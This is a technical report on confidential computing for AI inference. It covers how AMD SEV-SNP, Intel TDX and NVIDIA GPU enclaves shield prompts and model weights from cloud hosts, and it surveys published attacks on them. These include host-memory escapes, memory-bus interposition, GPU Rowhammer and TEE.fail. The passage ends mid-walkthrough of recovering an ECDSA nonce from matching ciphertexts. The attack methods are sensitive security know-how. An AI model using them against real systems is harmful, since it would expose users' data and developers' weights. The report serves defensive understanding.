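# Attacks on confidential AI computing: how cloud hosts can get past secure enclaves, and who must prevent it

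## How confidential computing is meant to protect AI workloads from the cloud operator

Confidential computing uses processor hardware to keep data secret while a computer works on it, even from the company that owns the computer. Ordinary encryption protects files on a disk and messages on a network, but a server that has to search a file or answer a message needs the plain text in its memory. Some cryptographic methods, of which fully homomorphic encryption is the best known, can compute on data while it stays encrypted, but they are slow. *Security Analysis of Confidential VMs on Modern Server Architectures* (Wilke, 2025) attributes their low adoption to this slowness and presents special hardware inside the processor as the alternative that commercial clouds now offer.

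Few people who use a large AI model own the machines it runs on. Their prompts go to a rented server, which very often also holds the developer's model weights, the billions of numbers learned in training that make up the model. Both the user and the developer have reason to keep the cloud operator from reading their data.

### What an ordinary cloud host can read

A cloud operator divides each physical server among several customers. Every customer gets a virtual machine, which behaves like a complete computer with its own operating system. A program called the hypervisor runs the virtual machines and keeps them apart. The term "host" covers the hypervisor, the server's own operating system and firmware, and whoever controls them.

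The separation between a virtual machine and its host works in one direction only. The virtual machine, or guest, has memory that seems to start at address zero, and the hypervisor uses a nested page table to translate those addresses into real ones on the server. The guest can reach only the memory this table lists for it, but the host writes the table and is not limited by it. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a privileged host can therefore read and write any memory, choose which physical page stands behind each guest address, pause or copy a guest at will, and control the guest's devices. Cloud operators respond with background checks and access audits, which govern staff but do not change the architecture.

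In November 2026, researchers read about 127 GB of a server's memory from their own virtual machine at the cloud provider DigitalOcean, according to The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026). On a shared server, that memory can include other customers' virtual machines. The researchers used a flaw that Oren Yomtov of the security firm Terra Security had found in KVM, the hypervisor inside the Linux kernel. The flaw involved the nested page table. Some hosts let a virtual machine run another virtual machine inside itself, and one way of resetting the inner machine left the processor with a pointer to a page that the kernel had already freed. Once the kernel reused that page, the guest could fill it with its own table entries and reach any memory on the server.

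The researchers only read from DigitalOcean's server. They tested writing on their own machine, where the guest changed 32 bytes of the host kernel's memory. The flaw affects only AMD hosts that allow nested virtual machines, DigitalOcean has patched its fleet, and there are no reports of the flaw's use outside research. Still, it had been in the kernel for just under four years, since a fix for a different security bug introduced it. KBY Technologies' *KVM CVE-2026-99312* (2026) noted that Debian's stable releases still lacked the patch three days after the flaw became public.

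It was also the third case of the autumn. In September, a flaw was found that could expose host kernel memory to guests on ARM64 servers (The Hacker News, *New Linux Kernel Flaw Gives ARM64 KVM Guests Read-Write Access*, 2026). In October, the PwnEscape flaw let a guest read host memory in the live sandboxes of the hosting company Vercel. The people who found it ran code on the host only in lab tests, according to The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026).

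In each of these cases the threat came from a guest, and the operator was defending against it. The usual reason for confidential computing is distrust of the operator, but it should also protect against another customer who breaks out of their own virtual machine. Asad and colleagues state that a customer who gains hypervisor privilege still cannot reach the memory of a protected guest.

An AI service keeps nearly everything worth stealing in host memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) lists the prompt, the generated answer, the weights and the KV cache, which stores a language model's intermediate results for the conversation so far. An ordinary server holds all of this in memory unencrypted. *EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) notes that most customers of the large clouds also have to share sensitive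 data and their training or fine-tuning code with the provider.

The damage depends on whether the attacker gets a prompt, which exposes one user, or the model's weights, which are the whole product. The weights of MiniMax-M2.7, one of the models that Asad and Grunseid ran, take up roughly 114 GB (about 229 billion parameters at four bits each). The researchers could read more than that on the DigitalOcean server.

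### What the hardware adds

A trusted execution environment (TEE), or secure enclave, is a part of a computer that the hardware shields from all other software on the machine, including the operating system. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, Schneier (2025) describes a division of roles in which the cloud operator runs the chip, the chipmaker secures it, and the customer controls the data.

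Intel's SGX, released in 2015, protects a single program, and at first developers had to rewrite their software to fit it. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX protect a whole virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine (CVM). A company can move an existing system into a CVM with few changes. Wilke says recent development has concentrated on SEV and TDX because of this convenience.

Inside the processor chip, a TEE's data is unencrypted, and the hardware controls access to it. Outside the chip, in the memory modules, the data is stored only in encrypted form. An encryption engine in the memory controller encrypts data as it leaves the chip and decrypts it as it returns, using a separate key for each CVM. On AMD servers, the AMD Secure Processor, a small second processor on the same chip, generates that key and never shares it with the host. When a CVM pauses and the host takes over, the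 hardware also encrypts the contents of the CVM's registers, which hold the data the processor is working on.

The host still schedules the CVM, supplies its memory and carries its network traffic, and it can switch the CVM off at any time. SEV-SNP does not guarantee availability, and probably no design could while the host controls the power supply.

Customers need a way to check that the protection is on, because an operator could run their software on an unprotected machine and claim it was protected. Attestation provides that check. It is a signed statement from the hardware that shows a remote party which software is running in a TEE and on what platform. The statement identifies the software by its measurement, a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint) that changes if even one byte of the software does. It also includes the TCB (trusted computing base) version, which lists the version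 numbers of the firmware and microcode the TEE depends on, so that a customer can refuse outdated machines. The signature is made with an attestation key, a secret key in the processor's signing chain, and the chipmaker's certificates authenticate that key.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose a law firm wants to ask a model about a confidential contract, and the model runs in a CVM on an AMD server. The steps below combine accounts by Wilke and by Asad and colleagues. The names and firmware details differ on Intel's TDX, but the logic is much the same.

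1. The AI company gives the host a starting image, which consists of firmware, a Linux kernel, a small initial file system and the kernel's start-up options. The image travels in plain text, so the company must leave all secrets out of it.
2. The host passes the image page by page to the Secure Processor, which puts each page under the CVM's encryption and adds it to a running hash. Each step takes in the previous hash along with the page's content, address and permissions, so a changed byte or a different loading order gives a different result. The final value is the measurement. From then on the host can load nothing more by this route, and the CVM starts at a fixed entry point.
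3. The software in the CVM generates a fresh pair of keys for an encrypted connection. The law firm's client program sends a nonce, a random number for one-time use. The CVM then asks the Secure Processor for a report and supplies 64 bytes of its own, a hash that covers both the nonce and the CVM's public key.
4. The Secure Processor signs a report with the measurement, the TCB version, the platform's security settings and those 64 bytes.
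5. The client checks that the signature leads back to AMD, that the measurement matches the software it expects, that the firmware is recent enough and that debugging is off. It also recomputes the 64 bytes. If the nonce is right, nobody is replaying an old report. If the public key is right, the connection should end inside this CVM and nowhere else.
6. Now secrets can flow. The model's owner will have made the same check beforehand and sent the CVM the key to the weights, which until then lay encrypted on a disk. The CVM decrypts them inside its own memory.
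7. The client encrypts the prompt and sends it. The host forwards ciphertext, the CVM decrypts the prompt and runs the model (on a graphics processor, to which NVIDIA's GPU confidential computing extends the protection), and the answer leaves encrypted.

*Here is a GIFT* (2026) describes a language-model service of this kind. Its users verify through attestation that confidential computing is on, and they open a secure channel to a monitoring program inside the CVM before sending any data.

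The measurement checked in step 5 covers only what the host loaded at launch. The starting software has to verify any files that the CVM later reads from disk and any code that it downloads. A measurement also identifies software without showing that it is safe. An image with a backdoor still gives a valid measurement, so the client needs another source to know which measurements to trust. Within those limits, attestation can also settle whether an organisation is running the program it claims to run, a concern that has little to do with spying. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) remark in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that it is not uncommon for organisations to claim to run one program while people suspect them of running another. For example, a customer who pays for a large model might wonder whether the provider is actually running it.

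The protection also depends on keeping the attestation key secret, since whoever steals it can forge reports. AMD derives the key from secrets fused into each chip at the factory and from the firmware version, so a firmware update brings a new key. Asad and colleagues recount how researchers, using software alone, chained several firmware flaws to extract the root secret from first-generation SEV-SNP chips, which was enough to forge reports for any TCB version. A patch has closed the first flaw in that chain. Intel's TDX depends partly on the security of the company's other TEE, SGX. An SGX enclave signs TDX reports, as *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023) explains, so an attacker who stole SGX's signing key could also pass off a fake TDX machine as genuine.

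### Confidentiality, integrity and freshness

The term "encrypted memory" can cover up to three guarantees. Confidentiality means that nobody outside the TEE can read the data. Integrity means that the hardware detects if somebody has altered it. Freshness means that memory returns the latest value written rather than an older one.

Freshness is the least obvious of these. Without it, if a CVM records in memory that it has withdrawn a user's access, an attacker who can neither read nor forge data could still put back genuine ciphertext saved before the change, which would give the user access again.

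De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues (2025), in *BadRAM*, compare the designs by what the memory encryption itself guarantees:

| TEE | Encryption | Scales to large memory | Confidentiality | Integrity | Freshness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic SGX | AES-CTR | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scalable SGX | AES-XTS | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| TDX | AES-XTS | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| SEV-SNP | AES-XEX (AES-XTS on newer chips) | Yes | Yes | No | No |

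The bottom row seems to conflict with Asad and colleagues, who write that an SEV-SNP guest reading a private page gets either the value it last wrote or an error. Both can be right, because AMD enforces this with a table rather than with cryptography. For every 4 KB page of memory, the processor's table records the page's owner and the address the owner uses for it. If the hypervisor substitutes a different page at that address, the new page's entry lacks the guest's confirmation, so the next access fails and the guest should shut itself down. This works well against a hypervisor. But because the table only tracks addresses, the protection depends on the memory module returning what the processor stored there. If somebody tampers with the module, no cryptographic check detects the difference.

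TDX has a modest integrity check. The processor stores a 28-bit tag with the data and recomputes it on reading, so a random forgery passes about once in 268 million tries. Wilke points out that the tag sits in the same memory as the data it protects, so an attacker with access to the memory module can put back an old value with its old tag, and the two will match. That is why TDX gets a "yes" for integrity and a "no" for freshness.

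Sources disagree about whether scalable SGX protects memory integrity. *SecScale* (2024) says that it does, through tags of this kind, and that only freshness is lost. Intel (2025), in a note on physical attacks, says its AES-XTS memory encryption offers limited confidentiality against physical attackers and no integrity or replay protection. Recent Xeon processors have an optional mode with cryptographic integrity, which may explain some of the disagreement. If a machine's configuration is unknown, the table's "no" is the safer assumption.

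Intel gave up guarantees that it already had because they were hard to extend to large amounts of memory. Classic SGX kept a version counter for each protected piece of memory and arranged the counters in a tree. Old data failed the check because its counter was out of date. But the hardware has to check data against the tree when it fetches from protected memory, and the tree grows with the memory it covers. *Performance Analysis of Scientific Computing Workloads on Trusted Execution Environments* (2020) gives 128 MB as the size of SGX's secure memory, and *Security, Performance and Energy Trade-offs of Hardware-assisted Memory Protection Mechanisms* (2019) puts the limit for programs at 93.5 MiB. The weights of MiniMax-M2.7 would need more than a thousand times that.

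In 2021 Intel brought SGX to its large server processors with a lighter encryption scheme. It depends only on the key, the address and the data, so there are no counters to store or check, and it can cover an entire server's memory. Early versions of SGX encrypted no more than 256 MB, while server chips must often encrypt terabytes, according to a press passage that a reader quoted under Schneier's post.

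The drawback is deterministic encryption, which turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext every time. This is good enough against an attacker who reads the memory only once, as in a cold boot attack, where someone chills the memory modules so that they hold their contents and then reads them in another computer. But a host that can watch the same address for hours can tell when a value changes and when an earlier value returns. Wilke and his co-authors used such patterns to recover encryption keys from SEV-SNP guests in laboratory attacks.

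Chipmakers address this weakness by restricting access to memory. SGX and TDX stop host software from reading or writing a TEE's memory, even in encrypted form. SEV-SNP originally blocked only writing. Newer AMD chips add an option, ciphertext hiding, that blocks reading too. Customers can require it in the CVM's launch policy and confirm in the attestation report that it is active. Host software can still read the ciphertext on older AMD chips, or wherever the operator leaves the option off.

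### Three attackers

The access rules restrict only software, so whether a guarantee holds depends a good deal on who is attacking. It helps to distinguish three adversaries when considering attacks on these systems.

The host with software control controls the hypervisor, the operating system and the firmware outside the TEE, but has no physical access to the hardware. This attacker could be a dishonest administrator, an intruder who has taken over the operator's systems, or a customer who has escaped from a virtual machine through something like the KVM flaw. SEV-SNP and TDX exist mainly to stop this attacker, but the host still decides when a CVM runs and which memory it gets. This gives it side channels, which leak information through how a computation runs, such as its timing or memory traffic, rather than through its output. Wilke showed on both SEV-SNP and TDX that a host can interrupt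 a CVM after every instruction and so trace what its program does. TDX has a built-in defence against this, but he found a way around it.

A host with brief physical access, such as a data centre technician, has the same software powers plus a few minutes alone with the machine. In a laboratory, De Meulemeester and colleagues used one-time access to a memory module and about $10 of equipment to make two addresses lead to the same physical memory. This bypassed AMD's bookkeeping and let them forge SEV-SNP attestations. AMD's firmware now checks for such duplicate addresses when the machine starts.

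People disagree about whether TEEs should protect against attackers with physical access. Wilke includes physical attackers among those that TEEs aim to stop, and Schneier calls physical access exactly the threat that enclaves are supposed to handle, but AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) puts physical attacks out of scope for SEV-SNP. Asad and colleagues accept that exclusion but acknowledge that it is odd. In most clouds the same company runs the hypervisor and owns the building, so the customer has to trust it as the building's owner while distrusting it as the hypervisor's operator. That is reasonable for a customer worried about hackers and other tenants, but much less so for one worried about the company itself.

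The outsider on the network controls no part of the server, but can watch, delay or redirect traffic between the client and the CVM, and can also sign up as a customer and send requests. The client relies on the encrypted connection for protection against interception, and on step 5 above, which ties that connection to an attested machine. The TEE does not protect against hostile requests, because it protects the environment and not the program running in it. A bug in the CVM's own kernel is as exploitable as on any other Linux system, and attestation only confirms that the kernel is the one the customer asked for.

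## NVIDIA's GPU confidential computing: how the protection reaches the accelerator

Large AI models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do thousands of calculations in parallel and have their own memory. A CVM protects only the server's main processor and that processor's memory. Because the host controls all attached devices, the CVM treats them as untrusted, and the hardware blocks them from its private memory. This works for disks and network cards, which only store or carry data that the CVM has already encrypted. But a GPU has to compute on the prompt and the weights, so it needs them in plain text.

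NVIDIA introduced GPU confidential computing with its Hopper generation (the H100) in 2023 and continued it in Blackwell (the B200 and B300). The GPU cannot provide the protection alone and has to work with a CVM on Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV. The CVM holds all the code and data before they go to the GPU and has full control over the GPU's configuration. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone who breaks into the CVM therefore undermines the GPU's protection too. So attacks on TDX and SEV-SNP matter to GPU customers even when the attacks don't target the GPU itself.

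The white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists software attacks, replayed data and "basic physical attacks" as in scope for NVIDIA's defenses, and sophisticated physical attacks and denial of service as out of scope. One stated goal is to prevent attackers from using interposers, small circuit boards that tap a connection, to get any information from PCIe (the link between the main processor and the GPU) or from DDR memory. NVIDIA can secure PCIe itself, but protecting DDR memory depends on the maker of the main processor, and AMD puts interposer attacks on memory out of scope.

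### From power-on to the first prompt

The host turns on confidential mode, which takes effect when the GPU next resets. The host could also load altered firmware onto the GPU, so the GPU has to prove its state to the CVM, which can't rely on the host.

The first defence is secure boot. An NVIDIA GPU contains several small control processors beside its computing cores, and they run only firmware signed by NVIDIA. The Foundation Security Processor starts first. It checks and launches the firmware of the GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the GPU's resources. The GSP then starts SEC2, a processor designed for confidential computing. Gu and colleagues took this order from an NVIDIA engineer's post on a developer forum, which suggests that the documentation is thin.

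Next, the GSP and the NVIDIA driver inside the CVM agree on a shared secret. They use SPDM, an industry standard for authenticating devices, and a key exchange that the host can relay but not decipher. Both sides then derive session keys from the secret. An H100 has 44 session keys, 32 of which belong to the copy engines, the units that move data in and out of the GPU. Each copy engine has separate keys for each direction, and separate keys for ordinary programs and the operating system's kernel.

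The GPU's attestation report shows whether its firmware is current and whether confidential mode is on, neither of which a valid firmware signature proves. At the factory, NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into fuses on each chip. The GPU combines this key with measurements of its firmware to derive an attestation key, and a chain of five certificates links the attestation key to NVIDIA.

A checking program inside the CVM fetches the certificates and replaces the root certificate with its own trusted copy, in case a compromised driver has supplied a false one. It checks with an NVIDIA server whether any certificate has been revoked. It then requests the report, verifies its signature, and compares the measurements with the reference values NVIDIA publishes for that driver and firmware. If all the checks pass, the CVM can set the GPU to "ready", and programs can run on it.

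A remote client needs two reports, one from the main processor about the CVM and one from the GPU, and some assurance that both come from the same machine. The TEE.fail attack showed that an attacker who can forge the first report can pair it with a genuine report from a GPU in another machine.

The GPU still has no access to the CVM's private memory, so the two exchange data through a bounce buffer, a region of ordinary memory that the host can also read. When the law firm's prompt arrives, the CVM encrypts it with a session key and writes the ciphertext to the buffer. A copy engine fetches the ciphertext, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it into the GPU's protected memory. The answer comes back the same way.

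This link has better encryption than the CVM's own memory. It uses AES-GCM with a counter that changes for every message, so the same prompt sent twice produces two different ciphertexts. The receiver keeps its own count, so a replayed message fails authentication. TDX and SEV-SNP memory encryption lacks this protection against replay, called freshness. Freshness adds little overhead on the link because messages arrive in a fixed order, whereas memory can be read at any address at any time.

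### What NVIDIA encrypts and what it only fences off

The prompt and the weights are in plain text inside the GPU. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same group's work, states that the design relies solely on access control to protect GPU memory and does not encrypt it at runtime. The GPU reserves most of its memory, for example 90%, as a protected region, and a firewall on the PCIe side blocks the host from reading it.

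The H100's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is sealed in the same package as the processor, whereas an ordinary server's memory modules can be removed by hand. An attacker would have to open the package and probe the connections inside, which would very likely ruin the chip, so NVIDIA treats an attack on the package as out of scope.

Other sources describe GPU memory differently. Asad and Grunseid, whose benchmarks used Blackwell GPUs, write that the weights stay encrypted in GPU memory, but they relied on the security guarantees without auditing them. NVIDIA's white paper is ambiguous because it describes data as decrypted on arrival in the GPU's protected memory but also mentions keys that encrypt "GPU memories". Of the three, only Gu and colleagues studied the protection itself, and they did so only on the H100. Until NVIDIA documents stronger protection, customers should assume that data sits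 in GPU memory as plain text behind a firewall.

Access control also covers the GPU's management interfaces. In a normal server, the host can read and change the registers that control the GPU. Data centres also have a separate management controller that can update a GPU's firmware and read its performance counters. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, confidential mode reduces the remaining management access to basic health data, disables the hardware debugging port and switches off the performance counters, which could otherwise serve as a side channel. A development mode called CC-DevTools keeps the encryption but turns the counters back on, so customers should make sure that production GPUs are not running in it.

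The two generations on the market differ mainly in how data travels:

| | Hopper (H100) | Blackwell (B200, B300) |
|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | Plain text behind a firewall | Sources conflict |
| Main processor to GPU | Encrypted, through a bounce buffer | Encrypted, through a bounce buffer; direct encrypted transfer planned |
| GPU to GPU | Plain text | Encrypted |
| GPUs per CVM | One, or all eight in a server | Up to eight |

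The largest models need several GPUs, which exchange data over a fast connection called NVLink. NVIDIA left NVLink unencrypted on Hopper for performance reasons, but Blackwell encrypts it. In the Hopper setup, all eight GPUs in the server belong to one CVM, so no other customer shares the connection, but someone who could tap it might read or alter the traffic.

Direct encrypted transfer would remove the need for a bounce buffer by letting the GPU read and write the CVM's private memory. It relies on two standards. IDE encrypts the PCIe link in hardware, and TDISP governs how a CVM comes to trust a device. The main processor, the GPU and any switch between them must all support this, and the software has lagged behind the hardware. Gu and colleagues report that both GPU generations still used only bounce buffers with version 590 of NVIDIA's driver. Linux gained its first support for PCIe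 link encryption in February 2026. In a paper dated June 2026, Asad and Grunseid still found bounce buffers in use on their B200s with a later NVIDIA driver.

Direct transfer also adds a security risk, because a compromised GPU can then damage the CVM's memory. With a bounce buffer, a faulty or compromised GPU can reach only the memory the CVM has shared.

NVIDIA announced Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, in January 2026. The company promises confidential computing across a whole 72-GPU rack, including the CPUs and the links between chips. The 2026 performance studies discussed below covered only Blackwell.

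### What the protection costs

Most operators would leave confidential mode off if it halved a server's output. NVIDIA says inference, the running of a trained model, reaches up to 98% of normal speed in this mode. Two groups of researchers outside NVIDIA have shown when that figure holds, though both work for companies in the confidential computing business.

Asad and Grunseid ran the same models on the same server with confidential mode on and off. Well-configured inference lost about 1 to 3% of its throughput. Standard software lost 30 to 40% in some set-ups, and training on eight GPUs lost 10 to 13%. The loss came from communication, as the GPU's calculations hardly slowed.

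The command channel is one source of delay. Each command that the main processor sends to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. This delay is negligible for one command, but generating a single token (a word or part of a word) can take about 180 of them. In a test program that sent the commands one at a time, each step took 2.41 times as long in confidential mode as it did without it. When the program bundled them into a single command, each step took 1.04 times as long.

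In some software, waiting causes more of the slowdown than the commands do. SGLang, a popular serving program, normally copies each finished token back to the main processor while the GPU starts on the next. In confidential mode, the copy goes through the bounce buffer and the GPU has to wait for it, which cut throughput by 34 to 39% on one small model. In a test on another model, patches that move the copying to a separate worker removed nearly all of the loss.

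Software cannot remove the slowdown from encrypting NVLink, which reduced the bandwidth between GPUs by 10 to 18%. MiniMax-M2.7 lost about 1.5% of its throughput on four GPUs and around 3% on eight, where communication between GPUs makes up more of the work. The loss was larger for short answers, about 14% at 256 tokens, because processing the prompt causes most of the traffic between GPUs and takes up a larger share of the total time when the answer is short.

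*The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) reached a similar diagnosis on two other Blackwell GPUs, the B300 and the RTX Pro 6000. Matrix multiplication on the B300 ran at 99.8% of normal speed, but language-model serving lost 13 to 27% of its throughput because of the link to the CVM. Software changes cut the loss to single digits, according to the research summary of the paper. NVIDIA's 98% is thus achievable, but a customer who only switches on confidential mode may get much less.

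### Looking inside an undocumented system

Most of what outsiders know about the security of NVIDIA's design comes from Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University. NVIDIA has published overviews and patents, but few specifications. It has released the source code of its kernel drivers and attestation tools, while the GPU's firmware and the main parts of CUDA, the software through which programs use the GPU, remain closed.

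The group used the parts of the system they could observe to infer how the rest worked. They added logging to the open drivers to record which of the GPU's control processors received each request. To observe the closed CUDA software, they replaced the encryption library it calls with a modified copy that recorded every use of a key. They compared the results with NVIDIA's patents, which are more detailed than the white papers but written in deliberately broad legal language. The sources sometimes disagreed. In an NVIDIA talk, the Foundation Security Processor produces the attestation report, while in the patents, SEC2 does. This difference does not affect the customer because both are inside the trusted part of the chip.

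They also acted as a hostile host on a server with AMD's SEV-SNP and H100 GPUs. In one test, they tried to read the GPU's entire 16 MB control register space. With confidential mode on, 99.78% of the roughly four million reads returned zero, but 1,042 returned actual values. NVIDIA has not documented what most of these registers do, and the group asked it to explain why they need to stay readable.

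The main part of the study followed data across the PCIe link, where the group identified six separate paths. None of the leaks they found exposed a prompt or a model's weights. What leaked was information about the work:

- **Commands to the GSP.** The driver encrypts the content of each command but leaves the queue's headers and position markers in plain text. A host can see when commands pass and sometimes infer their type. By changing the markers it may also be able to reorder, repeat or drop commands.
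- **Memory transfers through the GSP.** Across 4,394 transfers, those of 4,096 bytes took visibly longer than those of 256 bytes or less, so the timing gives away something about their size.
- **Memory faults.** The GPU encrypts its error reports, but the host can see when a new one arrives. Faults are rare, and the group rated the risk as low.
- **Unified memory.** This feature moves data automatically between the two processors' memories. The queue that sets up its secure channels is unprotected, so a host could try to point the GPU at false commands. SEC2 checks the signature on each command and should reject them.
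- **Memory wiping.** The commands that erase freed GPU memory carry signatures but no encryption. The signal that reports completion has no protection at all, because SEC2 can decrypt but not encrypt.

In the 2025 version, the group classed tampering with the unified-memory queue as denial of service, which is out of scope. In the 2026 version, it reclassified the tampering as a partial loss of integrity. The later classification seems fairer, since a host that influences which commands run, and in what order, does more than interrupt service. But the group did not turn any of these weaknesses into an attack that changed a model's output.

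The sixth path, CUDA, carries the prompts, the weights and the programs that run on the GPU. These are the most valuable data, and outsiders have been least able to inspect this path. The group could see which keys the software fetched but not how it used them, and they label their account of the rest as speculation. Asad and Grunseid counted calls to the decryption routine while a B200 sent 8.25 GiB of data back to the CVM. The calls covered 8.44 GiB, about what one would expect if all the data crossed the link encrypted. This does not rule out mistakes in how CUDA handles its keys or its smaller control messages.

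Gu and colleagues reported all their findings to NVIDIA before publishing. They recommend encrypting the queue information as well as the commands, and either making transfers take constant time or adding random delays. NVIDIA has already added a separate pair of keys for memory wiping in newer drivers, although one of the two was still unused when the group checked.

### Rowhammer on graphics cards

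A firewall around plaintext memory protects data only if the memory stores it reliably, and a Rowhammer attack can undermine that reliability. Memory chips store each bit as a small electrical charge. If a program accesses one row of cells often enough, charge can leak from the row next to it and flip a bit there. This lets an attacker change data without permission to write to it.

In 2025, researchers used an attack called GPUHammer to flip bits on an NVIDIA graphics card, but they could do little more than spoil a model's accuracy. Three stronger attacks, GPUBreach, GDDRHammer and GeForge, became public in April 2026 (The Hacker News, 2026). All three corrupt the GPU's page tables, which do the same job as the hypervisor's. Once an attacker's program can edit its own page table, it can read and write everything in the GPU's memory.

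*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this on an RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory that some clouds rent out. The attacker needs only permission to run an ordinary program on the GPU. The researchers found 34 bits that would flip in the part of the memory they tested, and nine of those were useful for the attack. Finding a useful bit took about three hours on average, and the takeover then took less than 20 seconds.

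They then showed what an attacker could do with this access. In 44 of 1,000 attempts, they captured a secret encryption key that another program held on the GPU for less than a millisecond. They also copied a language model's weights. Changing one instruction in NVIDIA's mathematics library cut the accuracy of five image-recognition models from between 57 and 80% to about 0.1%, with little change in running time. They were also able to take over the whole computer because NVIDIA's driver on the main processor used values written by the GPU without checking them.

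Computers normally use a unit called the IOMMU to limit which parts of main memory a device can reach. GPUBreach got past it by attacking the driver through memory that the GPU is allowed to use. The other two attacks did not work with the IOMMU on, according to reporting quoted in Schneier's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*. According to the same reporting, GeForge flipped 1,171 bits on an RTX 3060 and 202 on an RTX 6000.

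These were laboratory results, and nobody has shown that they carry over to confidential GPUs in data centres. Lin and colleagues say that no Rowhammer attack has yet succeeded on the HBM of server GPUs, and they list their attack's applicability to GPUs in confidential mode as unknown. They ran their tests with error-correcting code (ECC) switched off. ECC stores extra bits that let the memory detect and repair small errors, and the attack in its present form does not work with ECC on.

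Confidential mode also rules out the most obvious attacker, a stranger who rents time on the same GPU to hammer its memory. In the modes that NVIDIA's white paper describes, a whole GPU belongs to one CVM. The attacking program would have to run inside the victim's own CVM, which could happen if an AI service let its users run their own code there.

Rowhammer may still threaten confidential GPUs. NVIDIA's security notice says that several generations, including Hopper and Blackwell, may be susceptible. Researchers have also defeated ECC on ordinary server memory by flipping several bits at once. NVIDIA offers confidential computing on at least one card without HBM, the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, which uses GDDR7. The weakness in the driver does not depend on the GPU model. Lin and colleagues confirmed it on two other cards with simulated bit flips, across driver versions from 545 to 580. In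 a confidential system, that driver runs inside the CVM, alongside the protected data.

The researchers told NVIDIA about GPUBreach in November 2025, and the company replied that it might update its notice. The immediate step for operators is to turn on ECC, which on GDDR cards reduces memory by about 6% and speed by up to 10%. Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that left it off by default. NVIDIA could make the driver check everything it receives from the GPU and keep page tables away from memory that users control. A complete fix would need new hardware, either memory that counts accesses to each row and refreshes its neighbours in time or cryptographic checks that detect a changed page table.

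## TEE.fail: reading encrypted memory to steal attestation keys

A confidential GPU depends on the CVM that controls it, and customers can judge that CVM only by its attestation. In October 2025, *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and van Schaik LLC, showed that a host can forge the attestation. The researchers recorded the encrypted traffic between an Intel server's processor and its memory. Without breaking the cipher, they used these recordings to work out the secret key that identifies the machine as genuine. They carried out the attack in a laboratory, and The Hacker News (2025) reported that there was no evidence of its use in real attacks.

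### The same data gives the same ciphertext

In their simplest demonstration, the researchers wrote zeros, then ones, then zeros again to one address in TDX-protected memory and recorded the ciphertext each time. The first and third ciphertexts matched, so an observer could tell that the original value had returned. If the encryption had added something random to every write, the three ciphertexts would have been unrelated.

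Intel accepted this deterministic encryption to protect a whole server's memory. For each 16-byte block, AES-XTS mixes in a "tweak", a value that depends on the block's physical address and does not change from one write to the next. AMD's tweak also depends on a random seed, according to *Cipherfix* (2022), but the machine generates that seed only once, at startup.

An observer can exploit this without decrypting anything. In a collision attack, the observer watches whether the ciphertext at an address changes, which shows whether the program wrote a new value or the same one again. In a dictionary attack, the observer collects ciphertexts whose contents they already know and compares later ciphertexts against them.

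The dictionary only works for data with few possible values, which Intel's statement on the attack, *TEE.fail* (2025), calls "low entropy data". A legal contract or a block of model weights usually has too many possible values to list, so the method is poorly suited to reading prompts or weights directly from memory. A cryptographic key also has too many, but programs that use secret keys often handle secret numbers in small pieces, each with only a few possible values.

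In 2021, an attack called CIPHERLEAKS exploited the same weakness on AMD servers using software alone, because a malicious hypervisor could then read a guest's ciphertext. AMD listed the first three generations of its EPYC server processors as affected. The access rules of SGX and TDX blocked such software reads. But in February 2025, *CipherGuard* (2025) warned that any TEE with deterministic encryption is exposed if an attacker can read the ciphertext some other way, for example from the memory bus (the wires between the processor and its memory modules), which is where TEE.fail reads it.

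### How matching ciphertexts reveal a signing key

Intel's attestation uses a standard signature method called ECDSA. Each signature combines the private key with a fresh random number that the program uses once and throws away. In simplified form, the signature contains a value *s*:

*s* = (*h* + *r* × *d*) / *k* (mod *n*)

Here *d* is the private key and *k* is the one-time number. Everything else is available to whoever holds the signature: *h* is a hash of the signed message, *r* is a number computed from *k*, and *n* is a fixed public number. The notation "mod *n*" means that only the remainder after division by *n* counts. With two unknowns in one equation, the private key is safe. But anyone who learns *k* can rearrange the equation and compute the key:

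*d* = (*s* × *k* − *h*) / *r* (mod *n*)

*Sleep Reveals the Nonce* (2026) explains that any reuse, bias or partial knowledge of the one-time number *k* makes it possible to recover the private key.

The program never stores *k* where an observer can read it directly. But to compute *r*, it has to multiply a fixed point on an elliptic curve by *k*. To do this faster, it usually prepares a table of small multiples of the point, then works through *k* a few bits at a time, fetching the table entry that matches those bits. Careful programmers make this code "constant-time", so that its duration and the addresses it touches don't depend on the bits. The program still has to put the fetched entry somewhere, and once the entry reaches encrypted memory, an observer can identify it from its ciphertext.

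Take an invented example in which *k* has only six bits and the program handles two at a time. The table then needs four entries. Suppose that every entry passes through the same working address, once while the program fills the table in a known order and again whenever the program uses it. While the table fills, the observer writes down four ciphertexts:

| Bits of *k* that call for the entry | Ciphertext at the working address |
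|---|---|
| 00 | 7B |
| 01 | 3C |
| 10 | F0 |
| 11 | 58 |

The program now makes a signature, and the observer sees F0, 3C and F0 at that address. In the table, these correspond to the bits 10, 01 and 10, which together make the binary number 100110, or 38.

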